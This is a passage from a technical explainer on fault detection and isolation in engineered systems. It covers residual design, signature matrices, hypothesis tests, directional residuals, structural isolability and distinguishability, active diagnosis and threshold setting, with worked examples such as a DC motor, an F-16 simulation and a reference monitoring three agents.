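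Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose each sensor reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Four readings enter s₁, each multiplied by 2.5, so the standard deviation of s₁ is 2.5·0.1·√4 = 0.5. A voltage fault of size 1 then shifts s₁ only two standard deviations from zero. A threshold of 1 would miss that fault about half the time.

The noise in s₁ and s₂ is also correlated, with a coefficient of about −0.7, because both use the same readings. Testing each residual against its own threshold ignores this correlation. Gustafsson prefers to rescale the residuals so that their noise is uncorrelated and has unit variance. After rescaling, the voltage fault is about 2.7 standard deviations from zero. But each fault then moves both residuals again, so one can no longer read the diagnosis from a table of zeros and ones.

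### When a residual stays silent

If a fault is small, a residual that should react to it may stay below its threshold. The observed pattern then has a 0 where the matrix has a 1, and it may match the column of a different fault.

Suppose an operator monitors only r₁, r₂ and r₄, since the other three residuals can be computed from them. The column for the reference is 111, and those for the agents are 100, 010 and 001, so all four are different. Now suppose x is 10, but the reference predicts 11.4, and the healthy agents report 9.8, 10.0 and 10.1. The three residuals are −1.6, −1.4 and −1.3. With a threshold of 1.5, only r₁ raises an alarm, and the pattern is 100. The operator concludes that agent 1 is faulty, although the fault is in the reference and all three residuals are almost the same.

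Cao and Gertler call a matrix isolating if all its columns are different, a property often known as weak isolation. They call it strongly isolating if, in addition, changing 1s to 0s can't turn one column into another. The matrix with r₁, r₂ and r₄ is only weakly isolating, because changing two 1s to 0s in the reference's column turns it into an agent's column.

The matrix with all six residuals is strongly isolating. Each column has three 1s, so a column that loses one has too few to match any other. Cao and Gertler recommend this kind of matrix, in which every column has the same number of zeros in different places. In the example, r₃, r₅ and r₆ are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the full pattern is 100000, which matches no column. The three extra residuals add no independent information, but they prevent the wrong diagnosis.

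Strong isolation does not help when a residual fails to respond to any fault of a certain kind, and some residuals come close to this under particular conditions. In Nyberg and Frisk's example of a car engine, the air flow past the throttle stops depending on the manifold pressure when that pressure falls below 53 kPa. An error in the pressure sensor may then have no effect on a residual that compares the measured air flow with one calculated from the pressure. They mark such entries with an X, for "may react", instead of a 1.

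### Matching a column or eliminating candidates

Column matching gives a silent residual as much weight as an alarm. If a residual's row has a 1 for agent 3 and the residual stays below its threshold, column matching rules out agent 3. Nyberg (1999), in *Model Based Fault Diagnosis*, argues that this is usually unjustified. Thresholds have to be fairly high to keep false alarms rare, so small faults often go unnoticed. An alarm is therefore good evidence that one of the faults in that row is present, but silence is only weak evidence against any of them.

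In Nyberg's alternative, structured hypothesis tests, the null hypothesis for each residual is that there is either no fault or a fault that does not affect that residual. An alarm rejects this hypothesis, leaving only the faults marked in that residual's row. The absence of an alarm supports no conclusion. If there is only one fault, the candidates are the faults marked in the rows of all the residuals that raised an alarm.

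The two methods can give different results even when the matrix is strongly isolating. Suppose g(u) = 10 and the agents' outputs are 10, 10.6 and 12. Agent 3's output is 2 too high, and agent 2's is 0.6 too high because of noise.

| Residual | Value | Alarm above 1.5? | Faults it reacts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0 | no | reference, agent 1 |
| r₂ | 0.6 | no | reference, agent 2 |
| r₃ | 0.6 | no | agent 1, agent 2 |
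| r₄ | 2.0 | yes | reference, agent 3 |
| r₅ | 2.0 | yes | agent 1, agent 3 |
| r₆ | 1.4 | no | agent 2, agent 3 |

The pattern 000110 matches no column, so column matching gives no diagnosis. The hypothesis tests use only r₄ and r₅, so the missing alarm from r₆ does not affect them. One test leaves the reference and agent 3 as possible faults, and the other leaves agent 1 and agent 3. Agent 3 is the only fault in both, so it is the diagnosis.

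If there may be several faults, each alarm gives a conflict, and the diagnoses are the same as in Reiter's method: the minimal sets that include a member of every conflict, known as minimal hitting sets. Nyberg and Frisk describe an algorithm that finds all the minimal hitting sets by taking one conflict at a time:

1. Start with the empty set, which means that nothing is faulty.
2. The conflict from r₄ is {reference, agent 3}. The empty set contains neither, so replace it with {reference} and {agent 3}.
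3. The conflict from r₅ is {agent 1, agent 3}. Keep {agent 3}, which already contains a member. Extend {reference} to {reference, agent 1} and {reference, agent 3}.
4. Delete {reference, agent 3}, because {agent 3} is a smaller explanation.

The result is two sets, {agent 3} and {reference, agent 1}. The second would mean that the reference and agent 1 are both about 2 too low. Someone choosing between them would normally start with the smaller set, or the more probable one if the fault rates are known.

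Column matching could choose the nearest column instead of requiring an exact match. Here this would also identify agent 3, whose column differs from the pattern in one place, while the others differ in at least three. But counting differences treats missed alarms and false alarms as equally likely. When the fault is small and thresholds are high enough to make false alarms rare, missed alarms are much more likely than false ones.

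Hypothesis tests give less definite answers. When the reference was 1.4 too high, only r₁ raised an alarm, so the candidate set is the reference and agent 1. The evidence supports this set, but it doesn't tell the operator what to repair. With only r₁, r₂ and r₄, the method cannot rule out the reference, because all three residuals contain it. Ruling it out requires an alarm from r₃, r₅ or r₆.

Nyberg considers the objection that matching handles false alarms better. If a single residual raises a false alarm, matching often finds no column that fits and reports no fault, while hypothesis tests report one. Nyberg answers that raising the thresholds gives hypothesis tests the same protection. Higher thresholds also cause more missed alarms, but a missed alarm doesn't count as evidence in hypothesis testing. For naming a faulty agent, Nyberg's method seems the safer default, because it typically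 errs by leaving too many candidates, while matching can name the wrong agent.

A residual that raises no alarm can still help rule out a fault if the engineer knows enough about that fault. The assumption that a faulty component always shows a visible effect is called exoneration, and under it, a residual that raises no alarm clears the components it covers. Nyberg and Frisk illustrate the risk with a broken logic inverter that produces random zeros and ones, so its outputs may happen to be right for a while. If the only possible fault were an output stuck at 0, however, a single correct 1 would clear the inverter. Their method therefore allows a 1 in the matrix only where a fault is certain, or nearly certain, to cause an alarm, and uses an X everywhere else.

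Listing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. Nyberg and Frisk calculate that 20 components with two kinds of fault each have 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible conditions, but only 801 if at most two components are faulty at once. Minimal hitting sets make the full list unnecessary, because each one also represents every larger set that contains it. This method has to treat each component as either working or not working, with no description of how it behaves when faulty.

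### Using directions when there are too many faults

A pattern of alarms records only whether each residual is large. The residuals' relative sizes and signs contain more information, which is particularly useful when there are more faults than residuals. A set of n residuals defines a point in n-dimensional space. In a linear system without noise, a constant fault moves this point away from zero along a fixed line once any transient has died out. The size of the fault determines how far the point moves, but not in which direction. The diagnosis is the fault whose direction makes the smallest angle with the observed direction.

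In the three-dimensional space of r₁, r₂ and r₄, a fault in agent 1 moves the point along the first axis, a fault in agent 2 along the second, and a fault in agent 3 along the third. If the reference is too high, all three residuals fall by the same amount, so the point moves in a fourth direction, (−1, −1, −1). The case that matching got wrong had residuals of (−1.6, −1.4, −1.3), which is about 5° from the reference's direction and 50° from agent 1's, so the angles correctly identify the reference as the source of the fault.

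Gustafsson applies this method to a simulated F-16 aircraft with six faults and only four residuals, too few for a design with one residual per fault. The algorithm rescales the residuals to make their noise uniform, checks whether the point they form is far enough from zero to raise an alarm, and then finds the closest fault direction. It can reject the alarm if no direction is close. It correctly isolated four of the six faults at least 96% of the time.

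The wider the angle between two fault directions, the more noise the residuals can contain before one fault is mistaken for the other. Hu and Gertler state in *Design of Directional Residuals for Optimal Testability* that isolation is best when the fault directions are at right angles to one another. There can be at most as many mutually perpendicular directions as residuals, so if there are more faults than residuals, some fault directions have to be closer together.

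Combining the residuals suitably can increase the smallest angles between the effects of different faults. Omana and Taylor did this for a simulated chemical reactor, a heated tank with two valves and sensors for volume and temperature, in *Enhanced Sensor/Actuator Resolution and Robustness Analysis for FDI*. They increased the angle between the effects of a heating-valve fault and a volume-sensor fault from 2.86° to 56.94°.

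Omana and Taylor show that a sensor fault in a dynamic system can move the residuals in one direction when it begins and in another once the system settles, so they compare the residuals with the plane containing both directions. In Gustafsson's motor, a speed-sensor fault first moves r₁ and r₂ in the direction (0, 1) and finally settles in a direction 45° away. The first direction is only 12° from that of a voltage fault, so someone who used the first sample alone would mistake the sensor fault for a voltage fault.

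If an actuator's direction lies in a sensor's plane, no transformation of the residuals can move it out of that plane. Omana and Taylor then attribute the fault to the actuator if the residuals are close to its direction, and to the sensor if they are close only to the plane. They tested the method at 361 operating points, using a linear model fitted to one of them. The method isolated the temperature-sensor and heating-valve faults at every point. Faults in the outflow valve became ambiguous at some points, mostly where the tank's volume was more than 20% above the value used to build the model.

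Planes can also help identify two simultaneous faults. If the effects of the faults add, the residuals lie in the plane containing the two fault directions. Kościelny and Łabęda-Grudziak calculate this plane for each pair of faults and choose the one that makes the smallest angle with the observed residuals. This can separate pairs that produce the same pattern of zeros and ones, but not pairs that share a plane.

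Building a signature matrix requires knowing only which faults can affect which residuals. Directional residuals also require knowing the relative size of each effect, either from a model of the fault or from recordings made while it was present. Kościelny and Łabęda-Grudziak assume that these effects are linear, which they call a strong assumption because the effects of real faults often are not.

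## Faults that cannot be detected or told apart

Some faults produce the same signals as other faults or as normal operation. No set of residuals can distinguish them, even with a perfect model and noiseless sensors. An engineer can find most of these cases by analysing the model before building anything.

### What makes two faults separable

Nyberg and Frisk illustrate the problem with a battery, a switch and a lamp. The diagnosis system's inputs are the position the switch should be in and whether the lamp is lit.

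| Condition | Switch set to open | Switch set to closed |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | dark | lit |
| Switch stuck closed | lit | lit |
| Switch stuck open | dark | dark |
| Lamp broken | dark | dark |

A fault is detectable if it can produce at least one observation that the healthy system cannot. All three faults are detectable, but each in only one position of the switch. A broken lamp looks normal while the switch is open, and a switch stuck closed looks normal while it is supposed to be closed.

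Similarly, fault i is isolable from fault j if i can produce an observation that j cannot. The last two rows of the table are identical, so a switch stuck open and a broken lamp are not isolable from each other. Flipping the switch more often won't tell them apart, but a voltmeter across the lamp would.

Isolability can also hold in only one direction. Nyberg and Frisk give the example of a gas tank that may leak and whose pressure sensor may be wrong by any amount. The sensor fault can produce every reading that a leak can, so a leak is not isolable from the sensor fault. But a faulty sensor can also give readings that no leak would cause, so the sensor fault is isolable from a leak.

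For a given set of residuals, fault i is isolable from fault j if some residual reacts to i and not to j. An isolability matrix records the result for every pair. Each row is the true fault, and the crosses mark the faults that remain candidates however clearly the residuals respond. This is the matrix for the three agents if the operator computes only r₁, r₂ and r₄, which compare each agent with the reference:

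| True fault | Reference | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | × | | | |
| Agent 1 | × | × | | |
| Agent 2 | × | | × | |
| Agent 3 | × | | | × |

A fault in the reference can be isolated from one in agent 1, because r₂ reacts to reference faults but not to agent 1 faults. A fault in agent 1 can't be isolated from one in the reference with the same residuals, because the only residual that reacts to it also reacts to reference faults. Adding r₃, r₅ and r₆ removes all the crosses outside the diagonal, so the model allows full isolation and the problem was the choice of residuals. If a cross outside the diagonal remains even with every possible residual, the model doesn't allow those two faults to be isolated in that direction.

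### The structural test

Frisk and Krysander's method finds the faults that cannot be detected or told apart with a given model. It does not require computing every possible residual, which is impractical for a large model. The method assumes that each fault enters only one equation. If a fault enters several, a new unknown replaces it in all of them, and an added equation sets this unknown equal to the fault.

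A fault is structurally detectable if its equation belongs to the overdetermined part of the model. In the electric motor, that part consists of e1, e3, e7, e8 and e9. The resistance fault enters e1, and the faults in the current, speed and torque sensors enter e7, e8 and e9, so all four are detectable. A brake dragging on the shaft would enter e4, which is outside the overdetermined part. The drag would have the same effect as a heavier load, and since the load torque is unknown, the equations would still hold.

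One can test whether fault i is isolable from fault j by removing the equation that carries j and checking whether i is still detectable. Any residual built from the remaining equations is unaffected by j.

Take the current sensor and the resistance. Removing e1 makes e7 drop out of the overdetermined part, as it did in the search for MSO sets, so the current-sensor fault is no longer detectable. Removing e7 instead makes e1 drop out. Neither fault is isolable from the other. If we remove e8 or e9, the equations of the three other faults all stay in the overdetermined part. The full matrix is:

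| True fault | Resistance | Current sensor | Speed sensor | Torque sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | × | × | | |
| Current sensor | × | × | | |
| Speed sensor | | | × | |
| Torque sensor | | | | × |

This matrix is symmetric, as it always is for detectable faults in the structural test. Equations that drop out together form a class, and two faults are inseparable if their equations are in the same class.

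Replacing equations with a neural network does not remove these limits. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, train networks on healthy data to compute residuals, but use structural analysis to decide which signals each network receives. One of their examples has three water tanks in a row, each followed by a valve, and any tank or valve can be faulty. The only sensors measure the flow into the first tank, the pressure in it and the flow between the second and third tanks. The removal test puts faults in the second valve, the third tank and the third valve in one class, so a residual that reacts to one also reacts to the other two.

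### Choosing sensors

The motor needs a second way to determine the current. Frisk and Krysander find that one more sensor is enough, whether it measures the current i, the motor torque Tm or the load torque Tl. Measuring either torque works because the current determines the motor torque, and the load torque is the motor torque minus the net torque, which already has a sensor.

If we add a second current sensor, one sensor determines i and the other checks it even with e1 removed, so a fault in the original sensor stays detectable. The difference between the two readings is a residual that does not depend on the resistance. The new sensor can also fail, but Frisk and Krysander show that a fault in an added sensor is always isolable from the faults that were already detectable.

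For larger models, one method is to list the sensors that would meet each requirement, then find the minimal sets that contain at least one sensor from every list. This is the same hitting-set calculation that turns conflicts into diagnoses. In one example with five states and four faults, a sensor on x₁, x₂ or x₃ makes the first two faults detectable, and a sensor on x₁, x₂ or x₄ makes the third detectable. Any of the five sensors works for the fourth. The minimal sets are x₁ alone, x₂ alone, and x₃ and x₄ together.

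Isolating the faults as far as possible takes two sensors, for example on x₁ and x₃. The first two faults still cannot be told apart, even by measuring more states, because they enter the same equation in the same way.

### Why structural results are best cases

Structural analysis can find two faults separable when they are not. In an exercise by Frisk and Krysander, this happens when T is replaced with Tm − Tl in the motor model, the same substitution that hid a valid residual earlier. After the substitution, the removal test finds all four faults isolable from one another. With e1 removed, the analysis gets i from the current sensor, Tm from i, and Tl from the torque sensor, then uses the torque balance as a check.

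This apparent check doesn't test the current. The two torques appear only as the difference Tm − Tl, so whatever value the current gives for Tm, some value of Tl fits the torque sensor. The torque balance then checks only the difference, which doesn't depend on the current. The table of crosses cannot show this because it treats every appearance of an unknown as independent.

Knowing more about the faults can make them easier to separate than the table suggests. The structural test lets each fault vary over time in any way. If instead the resistance error fR and the current-sensor error fi are both constant, the electrical residual from e1, e7 and e8 equals R·fR·i for the resistance fault and −(R + Ka·ω)·fi for the sensor fault. Changing the load at constant speed changes the current, which changes the first expression but not the second.

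Nyberg and Frisk describe this as a choice between general and restrictive fault models. A general model covers more ways of failing, but makes faults harder to tell apart because more of them can produce the same behavior. A restrictive model separates faults better, but requires knowing how things fail, which is often hard to find out.

### The probability of naming the wrong fault

Noise can make two faults hard to separate even if they have different effects. Gustafsson rescales the residuals so that their noise is uncorrelated and has unit variance. The fault-to-noise ratio is how many standard deviations a fault of size 1 moves these rescaled residuals.

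If the diagnosis is the fault with the closest direction, the boundary between two faults lies halfway between their directions. Noise causes a wrong diagnosis when it carries the residuals across this boundary. For a fault j of size m, Gustafsson's formula for two faults gives

P(diagnose i | fault j) = Q(m·Fⱼ·sin(α/2)),

where Fⱼ is the fault-to-noise ratio of j, α is the angle between the two directions, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

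Suppose each agent's reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the reference has none. Then r₁, r₂ and r₄ need no rescaling. Suppose also that a faulty agent always reads too high and a faulty reference always predicts too low. An agent fault moves one residual, so its ratio is 1, while a reference fault moves all three, so its ratio is √3 ≈ 1.73. The angle is 90° between two agent faults and 54.7° between an agent fault and a reference fault.

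For a fault of size 3 in agent 1, the probability of blaming agent 2 is Q(3·1·0.707) = Q(2.12) = 1.7%. The probability of blaming the reference is Q(3·1·0.460) = Q(1.38) = 8.4%. Gustafsson collects such values in a matrix, which in this case has the following columns:

| Diagnosis | Fault in agent 1 | Fault in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8.4% | at least 97% |
| Agent 1 | at least 88% | 0.8% |
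| Agent 2 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Agent 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Each entry for a correct diagnosis is 100% minus the other entries in its column. It is a lower bound because the same noise can put the residuals on the wrong side of two boundaries at once, and the subtraction counts such cases twice. Halving the size of the fault to 1.5 raises the chance of attributing agent 1's fault to the reference from 8.4% to 25%.

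In Gustafsson's F-16 example, the calculated probability of mistaking a fault in the forward-acceleration actuator for one in the forward-speed sensor is 40%, and the probability of the reverse mistake is the same. For more than two residuals, Gustafsson's formula places the boundary midway between the two faults' shifts, so the two probabilities are equal for every pair of faults. In simulation, however, the method always identified the actuator fault but identified the speed-sensor fault only 72% of the time.

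A constant error in the F-16's altitude sensor left the residuals at exactly zero. No other measurement in the model depends on absolute height, so an aircraft with this fault looks like a healthy one flying at a different altitude. The detection rate was 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

### Distinguishability

Misdiagnosis probabilities depend on how the residuals are used. Eriksson, Frisk and Krysander (2013) wanted a measure that depends only on the model, and defined distinguishability using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, this divergence is

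K(p‖q) = average of log(p/q) over data drawn from p.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence K(p‖q) is zero if the distributions p and q are identical. According to *Entropy production and Kullback-Leibler divergence between stationary trajectories of discrete systems* (2012), the probability of attributing n observations to p when they come from q falls roughly as e^(−nK(p‖q)).

The distinguishability of fault i, at a given size, from fault j is the smallest divergence between the data that i produces and the data that j could produce at any size. With unit-variance Gaussian noise, the divergence is half the squared distance between the shifts that the two faults cause in the residuals.

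If agent 1 reads 3 too high, the error moves r₁, r₂ and r₄ by (3, 0, 0). A reference fault can only move them by equal amounts, and its closest match is (1, 1, 1). The difference is (2, −1, −1), whose squared length is 6, and the distinguishability is half that, 3. If the reference is 3 too low, the error moves the residuals by (3, 3, 3). The closest match from a fault in agent 1 is (3, 0, 0), which leaves a difference of (0, 3, 3) and a distinguishability of 9. The reference fault is therefore easier to isolate from agent 1's fault than the other way round.

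Distinguishability also limits the response of linear residuals. If the distinguishability of fault i from fault j is D, a linear residual unaffected by fault j can respond to fault i by at most √(2D) standard deviations of its noise. For agent 1 and the reference, this limit is √6 ≈ 2.45. The residual 2y₁ − y₂ − y₃ reaches it, since it responds by 6 and its noise has a standard deviation of √6.

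In *Quantitative Fault Diagnosability Performance of Linear Dynamic Descriptor Models*, Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk calculate the measure for Gustafsson's DC motor. The true fault has a constant size of 1, while the fault it is compared with may take a different value at every sample.

| True fault | Compared with | Window of 2 | Window of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | no fault | 0.037 | 0.593 |
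| Voltage | speed-sensor fault | 0 | 0.040 |
| Speed sensor | no fault | 0.072 | 0.915 |
| Speed sensor | voltage fault | 0.038 | 0.579 |

The distinguishability is zero for a window of two because a sensor error that can change between samples has two free values, enough to reproduce any pair of residuals. The earlier design could separate these faults with two residuals because it assumed that the sensor error was constant. A window of five gives eight residuals, and the sensor error has only five free values, so it can no longer reproduce the effect of the voltage fault exactly. It still comes very close, since a distinguishability of 0.040 means that the best residual responds to the voltage fault by only 0.28 standard deviations.

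Judged only by counting equations, both faults would be isolable at a window of five. Designers who require a minimum distinguishability may need other sensors, and Eriksson (2013), in *Diagnosability analysis and FDI system design for uncertain systems*, finds that the required level greatly affects which sensors are chosen. All these calculations also assume that the noise is known and the model is right, so model error can cause further confusion between faults.

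### Other ways for a fault to hide

Feedback control can hide a fault by correcting its effects. Take the system dy/dt + y = u, with a controller that adjusts u until the sensor reads 10. If the sensor starts to read 1 too high, the controller lowers the true output y to 9 and the reading returns to 10. Someone watching only the reading would see a brief bump. The fault is still visible in the input, which falls from 10 to 9, so the residual dy/dt + y − u, computed with the reading in place of y, settles at 1. But if an unknown load can act on the system, a load equivalent to 1 unit of input would produce the same settled values without a sensor fault, so the fault could no longer be detected from them.

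Other faults appear only under some operating conditions. Nyberg and Frisk describe a faulty air-flow sensor that service technicians found after a driver complained of heavy exhaust smoke. The sensor's error was negligible at high air flow but more than 30% at low air flow, so a test drive on a motorway could have missed the fault.

Several simultaneous faults can produce the same test results as a single fault or a different combination of faults. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) calls a system κ-diagnosable if its tests can correctly identify any set of up to κ simultaneous failures, which requires that no two such sets can produce the same results. With a reference and three agents, κ is 1, because equal errors in agents 2 and 3 can look the same as faults in the reference and agent 1. A fault that shifts all the agents equally leaves the residuals between them at zero.

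A fault may also be missing from the list. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both read 2 too high because they use the same faulty map. Then r₁, r₂ and r₄ are 2, 2 and 0. This direction is 35° from that of a reference fault and 45° from that of a fault in either agent, so the closest-direction rule wrongly identifies the reference as faulty. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) proves that its method eventually identifies the right fault under certain conditions, including that the fault is on the list.

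One safeguard is to allow the answer "unknown". *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Analysis and Open-Set Classification of Time-Series Data* (Lundgren and Jung, 2020) compares the distribution of new residuals with those recorded for known faults, again using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If none is close, the fault may be new. Lundgren and Jung tested the approach on data from a real engine. It can't recognise a new fault that resembles a known one. The shared map, for example, might be mistaken for a known fault if the operator allowed a wide enough margin.

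### Longer windows

Observations that look normal one at a time may be impossible as a sequence. In an example from Nyberg and Frisk, an unknown constant force pushes a cart, and a sensor measures its speed once a second. One or two readings can't reveal a sensor fault, because some starting speed and force will always fit them, but a third reading can. Readings of 5, 6 and 7 km/h fit a constant force, while 5, 7 and 7 do not, so in the second case the sensor must be faulty.

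*Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) makes the same argument for noisy systems. Two faults may produce overlapping distributions at any one moment but follow different trajectories, so the paper defines detectability over a series of time points.

A longer window delays the alarm and relies on the fault lasting long enough to fill it. It helps only if the two faults' effects differ at some point, so even a year of observations would not separate the broken lamp from the switch stuck open.

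### Active diagnosis

Passive diagnosis uses whatever signals normal operation produces. In active diagnosis, the operator applies an input chosen to make the candidates behave differently.

Nyberg and Frisk consider two actuators whose outputs add up to y = u₁ + u₂. A fault multiplies one actuator's output by an unknown constant. Suppose the commands are u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 4, and y is 7 instead of 6. Either actuator 1 is delivering 1.5 times its command, or actuator 2 is delivering 1.25 times its command.

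| Next commands | y if actuator 1 is faulty | y if actuator 2 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ = 4, u₂ = 8 | 14 | 14 |
| u₁ = 4, u₂ = 4 | 10 | 9 |

Doubling both commands does not help separate the two faults, because the ratio between the commands stays the same. If normal operation always keeps this ratio, passive data cannot separate the faults, however much is collected. Changing the ratio once is enough if the faulty gain is constant. If the gain can vary, actuator 2 could also produce 10 by delivering 1.5 times its command.

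Choosing an input automatically requires a measure of how well it separates the candidate faults. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences between one fault's predicted test results and those of every other fault. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* instead uses the smallest average separation over a window between the true fault and any other candidate. If that separation is zero for a sequence of inputs, the sequence cannot identify the fault.

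The minimum divergence seems a better criterion than the sum for identifying a single fault. An input that gives divergences of 10 and 0 between the true fault and two rivals has a higher sum than one that gives 3 and 3, but it cannot distinguish the fault from the second rival. The sum may still be useful for quickly ruling out many candidates from a long list.

A test input interrupts normal work and may be unsafe. An operator can command a parked vehicle to brake hard, but would hesitate to do so in traffic. The faulty component may also respond unexpectedly to the test. Intervening can be safer with software agents, because the operator may be able to replay a recorded run with one step corrected.

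### When the answer should be a set

If the available tests cannot separate two faults, the correct diagnosis contains both. For example, when the switch should be closed and the lamp is dark, the right answer is "switch stuck open or lamp broken". Nyberg and Frisk argue that this answer helps a technician more than a forced choice of one fault, which may often be wrong.

Failure rates help a technician decide which part to check first, but they don't make the candidate faults distinguishable. Suppose a motor's current-sensor faults are four times as common as its resistance faults, and either fault may vary in any way. A system that always names the sensor will be wrong in one case out of five, and a longer recording won't reduce that error rate. Reporting both candidates is always right, and it shows the technician that a second current sensor would distinguish them.

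Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the true fault stays among the candidates as long as there is no alarm, but a false alarm can remove it. Suppose agent 3 is faulty and r₅, which compares it with agent 1, correctly raises an alarm. The candidates are then agents 1 and 3. If noise also sets off r₁, which compares agent 1 with the reference, and we assume a single fault, the only candidate left is agent 1, which is healthy.

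## Setting thresholds when the reference model is only approximate

No reference model is exactly right, so a residual is rarely zero even when the system is healthy. Write it as

r = f + e,

where f is the effect of the fault and e is the model error. Suppose the designer knows that e always lies between −d and d. An alarm that goes off when |r| exceeds d is then never false, because without a fault r equals e.

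The drawback is that model error can hide a fault. With d = 1, a fault of 1.8 gives r = 2.8 if e = 1, but only 0.8 if e = −1, which raises no alarm. Detection is certain only for faults larger than 2d, because the error can subtract at most d, which leaves r above the threshold. Similarly, for a more complicated class of systems, *Fault Detection and Isolation of Uncertain Nonlinear Parabolic PDE Systems* (2022) proves that its method detects any fault that stays above twice the sum of two error bounds for long enough.

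If model error changes the residual by at most d, an alarm threshold of J is certain to detect any fault that contributes more than J + d. Lowering J makes detection certain for smaller faults, but some model errors then cause false alarms. Reducing d allows fewer missed faults and fewer false alarms, but requires a better model.

### How model error changes a fault's pattern

Model error can also lead to the wrong diagnosis, because a residual is insensitive to a fault only if the fault's effects on it cancel. For example, a pumping system might have two residuals, a and b. According to the model, a leak of size 1 adds 1 to a and 2 to b, a pump fault of size 1 adds 1 to a only, and a sensor fault of size 1 adds 1 to b only. The designer replaces b with s = b − 2a, in which the effects of a leak cancel. The patterns of a and s are 10 for a leak, 11 for a pump fault and 01 for a sensor fault.

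Now suppose a real leak of size 1 adds 2.3 to b instead of 2. Both thresholds are 1, and there is no noise.

| Size of leak | a | b | s = b − 2a | Pattern | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 10 | leak |
| 5 | 5 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 11 | pump fault |

The diagnosis is right for the small leak and wrong for the large one, because the part that does not cancel grows with the leak. Nyberg's hypothesis tests give the same wrong diagnosis, because an alarm from s rules out a leak. Raising the threshold for s to 2 prevents the error only for leaks smaller than 6.7, and it doubles the size a sensor fault must reach to be detected.

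Comparing directions works better here. The observed point (5, 11.5) is only 3° from the expected direction of a leak, and this angle is the same for a leak of any size. The threshold for s can also grow with |a|. If the designer knows that the factor of 2 could be off by 0.3 either way, a threshold of 1 + 0.3·|a| allows for it. At a = 5 the threshold is 2.5, so an s of 1.5 raises no alarm. A pump fault still triggers s once its size exceeds 0.59, compared with 0.5 under the fixed threshold, and nothing changes for sensor faults.

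### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold requires either a value for d or a description of the random errors. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) notes that researchers assume either that the noise has a known upper bound or that it is Gaussian. Gaussian noise can take any value, so no threshold rules out false alarms, and the designer has to choose an acceptable rate of them.

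A threshold of 2.58 standard deviations of the residual gives a false alarm in 1% of fault-free samples, which is 12 false alarms a minute if the residual is computed 20 times a second. Reducing this to one an hour requires a threshold of about 4.35 standard deviations, and an operator with many agents would need a higher threshold.

These figures assume that the errors in successive samples are independent, which is seldom true of model error. A wrong parameter produces much the same error for as long as the operating conditions stay the same. The detector may therefore raise no alarms for an hour and then alarm continuously for ten minutes.

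Without labelled examples of faults, the threshold has to be set from healthy recordings. In *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information*, Steude, Diedrich and colleagues (2025) give the example of flagging a subsystem when its residual is more than two standard deviations above the healthy mean. They calculate this threshold from healthy data kept out of training. A neural network usually fits its training data better than new data, so a threshold based on training errors would tend to be too low.

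### Thresholds that follow the operating point

Model error often depends on what the system is doing. Suppose g(u) ranges from 10 to 100 and can be wrong by up to 10% of its value. The smallest fixed threshold that never causes a false alarm is 10. When g(u) is 10, the error is at most 1, but only faults above 11 are certain to raise an alarm. An adaptive threshold of 0.1·g(u) lowers this limit to 2. When g(u) is 100, both thresholds are 10 and the limit is 20.

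*A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) credits the idea of adaptive thresholds to Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock, and says that Clark later chose them empirically, as functions of the system's inputs. It adds that an adaptive threshold can keep the false alarm rate constant throughout a process. This holds only if the designer correctly describes how the model's error varies.

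*Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (Riverso, Boem and colleagues, 2014) uses time-varying thresholds in networks of connected subsystems. Each subsystem has its own detector, which assumes known bounds on the measurement error and on the effects its model leaves out. There are no false alarms as long as the bounds hold. Avoiding false alarms is important in this design because an alarm automatically disconnects the subsystem to keep the fault from spreading.

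The threshold can also depend on the measurements. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022) starts with a threshold proportional to the overall size of the input and output signals. A fault that makes the signals larger would also raise this threshold, making the fault harder to detect. The paper therefore derives a second threshold, which falls as the residual grows.

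### Sets of healthy behaviour

Set-membership methods compute the set of all outputs that a healthy system could produce, given bounds on its parameters and noise. An output outside this set proves a fault, provided the bounds are right.

Suppose again that a device has output y = θu, where θ is a constant between 2.9 and 3.1, and that its sensor can be off by up to 0.2. At u = 5, a healthy reading is between 14.3 and 15.7. A reading of 17 therefore indicates a fault, while 15.6 is acceptable. If the device is healthy, the reading of 15.6 also implies that θ is at least (15.6 − 0.2)/5 = 3.08, so the next reading, at u = 10, should be between 30.6 and 31.2. A reading of 29.5 would have been acceptable on its own, since the original bounds allow 28.8 to 31.2, but a healthy device could not produce it after a reading of 15.6.

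*Adaptive Set Observers Design for Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems* (2010) sets fault thresholds for systems whose state changes over time. Its observers compute an upper and a lower limit for each state and signal a fault when the measurements fall outside those limits. The observers also compute an interval for the size of each fault. If that interval excludes zero, the fault is present, so the intervals help isolate faults as well as detect them.

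*Fault diagnosis for linear heterodirectional hyperbolic ODE-PDE systems using backstepping-based trajectory planning* (2020) estimates each fault directly and sets the threshold to the largest error that a bounded disturbance could cause in the estimate.

A threshold that guarantees no false alarms makes small faults hard to detect, because it allows for every error being at its worst at once, which rarely happens. If a residual is the sum of 100 independent errors, each equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the worst case is 10. The standard deviation is only 0.58, so a threshold at the worst case is more than 17 standard deviations from zero. A designer who can tolerate an occasional false alarm could set a lower threshold and detect much smaller faults.

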